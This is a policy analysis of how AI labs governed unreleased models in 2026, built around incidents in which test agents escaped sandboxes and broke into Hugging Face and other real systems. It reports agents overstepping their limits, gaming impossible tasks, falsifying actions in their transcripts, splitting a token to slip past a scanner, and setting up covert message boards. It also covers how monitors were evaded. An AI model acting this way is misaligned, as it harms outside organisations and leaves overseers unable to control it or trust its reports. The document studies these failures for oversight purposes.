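In the Argon report, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, which implies that the model had not reached the acceleration CCL. It also found that some components of the research "are getting automated, but humans remain involved". Automating machine learning research is one of the glossary's two examples of high-risk use, so some work inside Google already resembles the kind the company wants to review. The review is compulsory only if the model doing the work has reached the stealth TCL or a research CCL.

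Google published these findings in connection with a release, and its framework does not require a similar report on a model that stays inside the company. Google still aims to inform governments about unmitigated risks only when a model is at a CCL, not when it is at a TCL. The GovAI reviewer suggested that Google publish something like Anthropic's Risk Reports.

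## What unreleased models did in 2026

In early 2025, the evidence that an unreleased model could cause harm came mostly from controlled experiments. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' real systems. Several of these models were unfinished or never meant for release, and the companies were testing them at the time.

### OpenAI's long-running model

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old claim in geometry about how many pairs of points in a set can lie exactly one unit apart. The company had built the model to work on its own for very long periods and let staff use it in a limited, monitored way. It then suspended their access, and OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why.

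One failure happened during an internal OpenAI evaluation based on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack. The contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for code, and the model followed those instead. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour looking for a flaw in its sandbox, found one and posted its method. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in a series of record-breaking entries, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

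In another case, the model tried to recover private solutions that other systems had submitted to the problem it was working on. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access token, so the model split the token into pieces to disguise it. It told the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner. Each step looked acceptable on its own, so a safeguard that checked single actions did not stop the sequence.

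Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. It also added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it. The user, who wants the task finished, then decides whether to continue.

OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier failures with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company rated the ones they missed as low severity. In one, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' computing environments. In another, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill. The low rating for that action seems partly due to luck, since the command timed out.

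Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework called for tests before this limited internal use. OpenAI had evidently run some, since it wrote that its existing tests had not captured the behaviour. The framework's safeguards against misalignment clearly applied only to large-scale internal use, so they probably did not apply here, whatever the model's cybersecurity rating.

Running the same tests earlier would not have helped, because OpenAI had designed them for shorter tasks. A longer test probably would have helped, and the GitHub incident did happen during an evaluation. But a test long enough to reveal this behaviour also gives the model time to escape, so the test needs the same containment and monitoring as real work.

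### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to training runs in May. The company had meant many of the agents in these runs to work alone and without internet access. One agent left a note asking for a file it could not reach on an internal server that supplied software packages. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became an unauthorised message board.

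| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Started the message board during training, then reached the internet | One team noticed some of this activity in late May |
| 26 and 27 June | Took administrator control of the package server during a hacking test | Investigated an alert and decided that the test need not stop |
| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Blocked the known flaws, rebuilt the server and resumed testing |
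| 8 to 13 July | Started a new message board, reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the intrusion |
| 19 and 20 July | Took administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI | Investigated an alert, stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

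A research model that OpenAI never intended to release drove most of the attack. A small number of staff used it for internal research, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI does not say in its accounts that this was the long-running model that worked on the Erdős problem, although both were persistent.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. It had been in limited preview since 26 June, and Box's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol model card* lists its release date as 9 July, the day after the agents started the second message board. The copies under test lacked some of the safeguards in customers' copies. On 19 July, agents running a third model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to OpenAI's package server. OpenAI did not intend to release that model either, though it belonged to the same family as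 Astra, the company's next commercial model.

OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine about 1,300 transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

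Most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had a task that was impossible to solve as instructed. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret answers without solving the tasks. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the answers the agents already had would probably have passed.

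Wijk and colleagues also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had falsified. All the detected cases were small trials, but they still made part of the record unreliable, and many safeguards depend on such records.

Some agents recognised the attack as unethical and refused to join, while others had similar misgivings but joined anyway. Copies of the same model could therefore act differently in the same situation, so a test with only a few runs might have missed the problem.

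### Whether OpenAI's thresholds covered the break-in

The agents were being tested, so the problem was the safeguards around the test rather than the duty to test. The research model was under evaluation and had few users, so on any ordinary reading the trigger of large-scale internal deployment had not been met.

A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards during development as well. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI and the founder of the Midas Project, who both thought the models appeared to have reached it. OpenAI evidently did not put the research model at that level. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, calls Astra the first model the company was designating as Critical.

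The critics have a strong but inconclusive case. The agents found and exploited previously unknown flaws without human guidance, as the definition of Critical requires. But the definition also requires a model to be able to do this across many well-protected systems, and the agents succeeded mainly against one outside platform and OpenAI's own infrastructure. They also worked in a group of hundreds and used a great deal of computation.

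But OpenAI's framework called for additional safeguards during development even if the company only forecast that a model would reach Critical. Agents took administrator control of the package server on 26 June, almost two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. The takeover gave the company good reason to consider such a forecast.

On the same day, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that Sol was below Critical. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model had found bugs but not produced a complete working attack on its own. That result may well have been accurate for the conditions tested, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents on the message board reached some milestones none of them could have reached alone. Testing one agent at a time can therefore understate what many copies will do once they share discoveries.

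Testing scheduled by compute might also have missed the danger. OpenAI described the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. If that includes training compute, the company's 2023 framework, which called for testing at each twofold increase in compute, might not have required new tests between the two models. Their post-training differed, and the research model's persistence and collaboration were both central to the attack.

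### Warnings during training

OpenAI could plausibly have caught the behaviour before the July tests by measuring it at successive checkpoints during training. It later examined a training run that contributed to the research model and found that, as the run went on, agents probed the limits of their environments more often and serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common. Training had also rewarded some of the complex cheating.

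The monitors that detected the trend had been improved after the incident, using what was then known about the agents' behaviour. Monitors from May might have detected less. But staff already had two warnings without any new test, one from the team that noticed the activity in late May and one from the alert on 27 June. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the message board was. More testing would have helped little unless someone had passed on the findings and had the authority to stop the run.

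Before the incident, OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of models in many of its largest reinforcement learning runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. In August, it began to require such monitoring more widely. The company estimates that its August monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when it ran the same evaluation with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. Both findings come from OpenAI's own reconstruction, but they suggest that safeguards written for deployment would have been useful during testing.

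### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model might have obtained internet access. A model had broken into real systems in six of those runs. Anthropic then found a seventh such run among transcripts that its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases of similar severity.

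| Model | Release plans | What it did | When it saw signs that its target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 | Unfinished version of a commercial model | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |
| Opus 4.7 | Commercial model | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target | Continued |
| Mythos 5 | Commercial model | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Argued that it was in a simulation |
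| Internal research model | No general release planned | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models did not have to escape from a sandbox. Each worked alone and kept to its assigned task.

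Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. In a later assessment, it withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed, because it had relied too heavily on their stated reasoning. Anthropic also reran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, editing the evidence the model saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

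Anthropic's rules had also changed between the incidents. The Opus 4.6 checkpoint's incident happened in January, under version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which had lighter controls for safety testing. The later incidents fell under the rules on Risk Reports. Because the research model was roughly as capable as Mythos 5, it probably would not have counted as significantly riskier once Anthropic had analysed Mythos 5, and so would not have needed its own public analysis. Under the policy, a break-in during a test does not by itself trigger such an analysis.

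Earlier versions of Anthropic's usual tests would probably have missed the behaviour, since its pre-release audits found no signs of misalignment this severe. The company had never given a model a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, but it has now added such tests. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

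The January run was an early test of an unfinished checkpoint and had an alarming result, but Anthropic did not discover it until August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The earliest of the other three incidents dates from April, so Anthropic could have closed the internet connection before all three if someone had read the January transcript promptly.

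Better monitoring only partly solves this. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, missed the Mythos 5 case because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning, but the company's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that every task has a solution, tell the model which systems are off limits, and monitor each run as it happens.

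A check during training worked better in February. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that had never mentioned one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company discarded three days of reinforcement learning, returned to a checkpoint saved before the model had learned these habits, and changed the training tasks. Staff were looking for signs of cheating during the run, and no compute interval or capability threshold prompted the response.

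Anthropic later tested how much such faults matter by training a model on 80 practice environments in which cheating could earn a reward. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. Before that training, it did not behave nearly as badly. This supports checking the training tasks as well as the checkpoints, although the faults were far more concentrated than they would be in a normal run.

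### Meta's test

On 5 August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another organisation during a cybersecurity test. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported that Irregular, an outside testing company, had mistakenly given the model internet access. The model then exploited a security flaw in a third-party service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had changed the victim's internal systems.

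Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) places the test before deployment, so the model would have been unreleased at the time. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's own statement very brief and vague. The statement did not name the model, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether Meta's safety framework had already required any safeguards.

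Checking the sandbox's internet connection would probably have prevented the break-in. It is much less clear whether testing the model earlier would have revealed that it would attack a real target. US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive and questioned the company's real-time detection and its process for authorising weaker safeguards during tests.

### Limits of the evidence

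These incidents cannot show how often an unreleased model causes harm in ordinary staff use. Nearly all come from hacking tests, in which the company asks a model to attack something and switches off some safeguards. Broken or impossible tasks added to the pressure to cheat. The incidents are also not fully independent, because Irregular was the outside testing partner for both Meta and Anthropic. Five reports of open internet connections may therefore reflect one vendor's practices more than the whole industry's.

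The companies also supplied most of the facts, and early accounts can be wrong. OpenAI first wrote that its models had attacked Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the transcripts, concluded that learning about the scorer was the more important motive. Anthropic changed its view of its own models within weeks.

OpenAI gave outside investigators useful access but set its limits. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well safeguards worked and how the company responded. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, though the investigators said they had noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They spent six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators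 could not rule out that it had misled them.

A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called these terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access that US transport accident investigators get. METR itself has proposed that investigators also trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the planned remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The missing link to training matters most for the question of when to test, because OpenAI is the only source of evidence that the behaviour grew from one checkpoint to the next.

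### The lead of internal models over released ones

Mathematical results from 2026 give some idea of how far internal models were ahead of released ones. OpenAI announced the Erdős result in May, and in late July it still allowed only limited internal access to the model behind it. In early August, OpenAI reported that its Astra model had solved ten long-standing mathematical problems for about $2,000 each, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026). Astra had still not been released on 1 September.

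The October results were much larger. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). Ten days later, an internal Claude model found the core of a faster method for 3-SAT, a basic logic problem that many computer scientists had assumed requires exponential time. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) reports that the model did this without human input.

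These dates give only a rough measure of the lead. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 24 days after the 3-SAT result. Customers waited less than a month for the internal model if it was an early version of one of these, but they may never get it if it was a separate research model.

The companies also chose which successes to announce. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), so the model made progress on about 9% of them. A proper comparison would give the best public model the same problems and the same amount of computation. The test on solved research problems in Anthropic's August Risk Report came closer to this. On that test, the unreleased Model 2 clearly led Mythos 5, but by far less than a list of famous problems might suggest.

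In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October the agents it uses for its own research completed 46% of the tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. A rise like this can come from better models, better tools or staff learning which tasks to hand over, so it does not measure the gap between internal and public models. The agents succeeded in only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users, but in 79% of those that involved monitoring training runs. Agents therefore now help to supervise the training runs in which the company would test its next checkpoints.

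## How OpenAI extended its safeguards to training after August 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had two warnings that a model could be dangerous before release. Its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and on 7 August OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It then paused some of its training, made monitoring compulsory for much of the rest and agreed to let outside researchers examine unfinished models. It announced nearly all of this in blog posts, so it is often hard to tell which measures it has promised to keep.

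### The finding on Astra

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework called for safeguards during development if a model had reached, or was only forecast to reach, the Critical capability threshold. OpenAI had also promised to halt development of such a model until it had worked out which safeguards would be sufficient.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days, the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. In response, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra wherever stricter security controls were not yet in place. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required the company to slow development until it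 had the right safeguards.

A test of an unreleased model led directly to safeguards during development, as the framework intended. It is less clear whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt, because some training and testing of Astra continued under the stricter controls. This was consistent with the promise if those controls were the safeguards OpenAI had said it would work out first. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether they were, because OpenAI listed the kinds of control it was adding but apparently published no separate standard for the Critical level.

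OpenAI could also argue that the promise applied only once a model had definitely reached Critical, and it announced on 1 September that Astra had. By then, in tests led by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and built an attack that took effect when the browser opened a file. It had also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI released the model later that month as GPT-6 Astra, its first release at Critical (OpenAI, 2026).

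OpenAI wrote that its safeguards for such a model had to address both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. It said the second danger exists during internal development as well as after release. For a model at the High level in cybersecurity, the framework had listed safeguards against misalignment only for large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI was now also applying them to training for a model at the Critical level.

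### Pauses in training

OpenAI disclosed on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During the pause, it strengthened its research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring. OpenAI later wrote that the pause followed the Hugging Face incident, so the break-in probably prompted it more than any capability threshold did.

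OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer. Meanwhile, it ran smaller-scale training and tests to check its safeguards and gather evidence that the models behaved as intended. It restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. The runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra, which were very likely to be Critical as well, so the framework's rule on forecasts called for safeguards from the start. OpenAI wrote that new safety and security requirements were in place, but it did not say how much evidence of good behaviour it had needed to restart the run.

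In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

OpenAI was resuming frontier training with stronger defences by 23 October, when it published *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It had built an offline environment for training and testing, and had its strongest models attack the boundaries. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to seal a program off), new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI was right to look for these weaknesses itself, but the results suggest that a sandbox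 that contained one generation of models may not contain the next. A safeguard that was adequate at one checkpoint therefore needs to be tested again as the model improves.

### Monitoring as a condition of training

In the August post, OpenAI also said it now required monitoring of all RL training, and of all evaluations involving tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools, whatever the purpose.

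OpenAI also aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system finding something of concern. If the alert concerned a critical security boundary, staff had another 30 minutes to establish that it was false. Otherwise, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity. Under this rule, staff would probably have had to pause the hacking test on 27 June, when they investigated a genuine alert and let the test continue.

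The rule applies to a model before it reaches any threshold in the Preparedness Framework, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. But someone still has to judge whether a research model is as capable as Sol. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had not monitored the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A similar misjudgement could wrongly exempt another model from the rule. Monitoring every run with tools would remove the problem, but it would cost more.

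OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitored, where inference is the computation a model uses to produce its outputs. The share is lower for a training run as a whole, because RL also uses compute to update the weights, so Constantin's description of it as "a fifth of the machine" is too high. If inference took up 70% of a run's compute, for example, monitoring would add 14% to the total (0.2 × 70%). This is still a substantial amount, and OpenAI noted that it varied widely between kinds of work.

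The cut-off may since have moved. In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* described monitoring every RL run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This cut-off is higher, because Astra is more capable than Sol, but the monitoring also covers evaluations without tools. OpenAI may have both rules.

The August changes strengthened safeguards during training much more than they strengthened the duty to test. They did not set a schedule for testing checkpoints for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI wrote that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, which implies repeated behavioural tests, but it gave no interval for them in compute or time.

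### A safety case before a run continues

On 28 September, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, writing that structured safety documentation "should be required" before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case like those in aviation or nuclear power. The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI would be hard, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

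The journalist 卜, in the Chinese-language *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the review would work:

1. The training team documents how it has trained the model to behave well, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
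4. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, OpenAI must have a plan ready to pause every affected run at once.

The individual vetoes are a strong feature, because the head of safety could stop a run even if everyone responsible for research progress wanted it to continue. But all the reviewers work for OpenAI, and they can only act on what they know. In July, the leaders handling the outage did not know how significant the agents' message board was. The dissenting report might give them such information, and the guidelines would also give internal oversight bodies access to the safety case. Another provision would pause a run automatically if staff did not acknowledge a high-priority alert in time. That would not have helped with the 27 June alert, which staff investigated.

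These guidelines would require a satisfactory argument about misalignment before further training. Google DeepMind's framework requires safety cases for some internal deployments but expressly not for further development, and Anthropic's current policy sets no comparable condition on training runs. It is less clear when an RL run already under way would need a new safety case. Training could stop at any checkpoint, and a safety case written in the first week might no longer hold for the model in the fifth.

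The guidelines also include a duty to publish that applies whether or not a model has been released. After investigating a serious misalignment incident, OpenAI would publish its conclusions and the changes it had made, and it would notify affected third parties as soon as possible. An incident involving an unreleased model could therefore lead to a public report, but a dangerous result in an ordinary test would not lead to one unless OpenAI counted it as an incident.

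卜's article presents the guidelines as requirements, but OpenAI called them "initial guidelines", expected them to change and was still putting them into practice inside the company. They are best understood as a description of what OpenAI was trying to do.

### What OpenAI does, has promised and hopes to do

OpenAI brought its practices together on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into three stages. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes. For internal deployment, it tests their alignment and closely monitors what they do. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment at a larger scale. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), training takes place offline and stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also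 halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop.

The automatic stop matters more than the 35-second shutdown time. Under the August time limits, an alert and its investigation could together take an hour, about a hundred times as long as the shutdown. An automatic stop avoids that delay, but only if the monitor detects that the model is online.

The division by stage also improves on the Preparedness Framework in one respect. Version 2 listed no safeguards against misalignment for a model that reached High in AI self-improvement, even if staff used it widely. In the November account, OpenAI describes alignment tests and monitoring as part of internal deployment in general, so a model used as a research assistant would get them without first reaching High in cybersecurity.

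The measures differ in how firmly they bind the company.

| Measure | Status | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards during development at Critical | Commitment in the Preparedness Framework | A model reaches Critical, or OpenAI forecasts that it will |
| Monitoring of RL training and evaluations | Current practice, which OpenAI describes as required | A model is as capable as a named earlier one |
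| Offline training with an automatic stop | Current practice | Training or research use |
| Safety documentation before an RL run continues | Guideline that OpenAI was putting into practice in September | A decision to start or continue a frontier run |
| Safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation | Aspiration | None yet |
| A revised Preparedness Framework | Promise without a date | None |

OpenAI wrote in August that it would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment, and in September that it was working on a framework to codify its guidelines on safety cases. It does not appear to have published either by early December 2026. When OpenAI confirmed in September that Astra was Critical, it used the definition from Version 2 of April 2025, the latest known version.

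A company can abandon a practice more quietly than a rule in its published framework. California's SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its official framework, but OpenAI's, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, predates all these measures. OpenAI wrote that it would update the framework as its processes changed, so it could still add the monitoring rule or the safety documentation. Until it does, a regulator would find it much harder to hold OpenAI to a promise made in a blog post.

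The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, wants to develop common practices for this period. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The institute does not seek to impose requirements on companies, but hopes best practice can later inform formal standards.

### Outside assessors and their access

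OpenAI's safeguards during training are hard to verify from outside, and its own staff decide whether they are working. Anthropic pledged a remedy before OpenAI did. It would bring in embedded evaluators, who are independent researchers working inside the company with access to models and records much like that of its staff. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes these commitments as covering training, evaluation and deployment.

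Apollo Research had an interest in such a programme, since it hoped to take part, but its argument is sound. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident, because that behaviour arose much earlier. They also miss risks that depend on the company's procedures, such as the risk that its monitors don't cover every use of a model.

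A recent test supports the case for outside access. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports that two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to evade the monitoring in place on 21 July, and reported that OpenAI was not monitoring RL runs when the testing began. OpenAI had said that frontier RL runs were one of the main areas its monitoring covered before the incident. The two accounts may refer to different systems, but without the researchers' report, outsiders would not have known to ask.

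On 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers during training, tests or internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | Can sample checkpoints and set its own priorities within the run |
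| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; at least one internal-only model |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings |

METR's assessment comes closest to an outside review of checkpoints. METR's staff can compare versions from different points in a single training run and may see when an unwanted behavior began. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident could not do this because OpenAI had excluded training from the scope of their investigation.

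Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the agreement bars the group from publishing any results on models that only OpenAI's staff use. Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo has somewhat better terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but cannot ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the omissions affect its conclusions.

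Critics focused on the gap between the programme and Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, which could discourage employees who have noticed a problem from coming forward.

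OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to other employees. OpenAI's reply is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but it doesn't justify calling the access employee-like. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the four-month pilot. Nightingale's researchers thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

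Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought OpenAI seemed to be retreating from Altman's September pledge. The company presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz found it plausible that the programme satisfied the accord, and added that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do any of this. OpenAI's first assessments focus on models in training and internal use, so the company evidently considers checks on unreleased models a way of meeting the accord. OpenAI's interpretation does not establish that the accord obliges any company to test a particular checkpoint or publish an assessor's findings.

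### Perplexity as a shared limit

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published an essay proposing common limits on training at every company, based on perplexity and other measurements. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that developers would promise not to exceed a limit until they understood their models' behaviour much better and had better tools to monitor them. They would also agree on common tests and check each other's safety claims.

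Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Its standard definition is e^(−*L*), where *L* is the average natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next fragment of text. A model that always gave the correct fragment a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. OpenAI published a score of roughly 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and scores below 0.8 for its latest models. Since standard perplexity cannot be lower than 1, these figures must use another scale, perhaps a logarithmic one.

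The prediction score is useful for this purpose because a developer can measure it on any checkpoint, even early in pretraining, before the model can follow instructions. The measurement requires no sandbox and no skilled tester to draw out hidden abilities. A limit on the score could therefore stop a run before staff had used the model. The idea resembles the compute schedules of 2023, when Anthropic suggested tracking the same kind of score to estimate effective compute. Those schedules only determined when to test, whereas OpenAI's proposal would limit how far a company could train a model.

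Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted laboratories to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improved. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" and wrote that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not propose a figure for that limit, and Constantin notes that they also did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

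Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December 2026 in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that limits based on it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

The Hugging Face break-in supports the first objection, because the persistence and collaboration behind it came from post-training, which might barely change a model's perplexity. The fall in OpenAI's scores as its models gain new skills does not show that better prediction produced those skills, because the models also differed in their post-training. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" allows for this problem, but OpenAI would then have to rely heavily on those other measurements.

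Developers may be particularly tempted to game a measurement when a better score brings a restriction. A developer near a limit would want its model to look worse at predicting text, and could probably achieve this with a little extra training that left the model's useful abilities intact. Outside assessors could reduce the risk by measuring earlier checkpoints themselves, if they had access.

Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning (RL) is the most serious for safety during training. A company that had reached a perplexity limit could stop pretraining and use its remaining computation for RL, and the limit would not account for most of the resulting gains. OpenAI found that its agents probed the boundaries of their environments more often as an RL run went on, so the limit could lead developers to rely more on the stage of training that has caused OpenAI the most trouble.

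## Four unreleased models under the texts in force in December 2026

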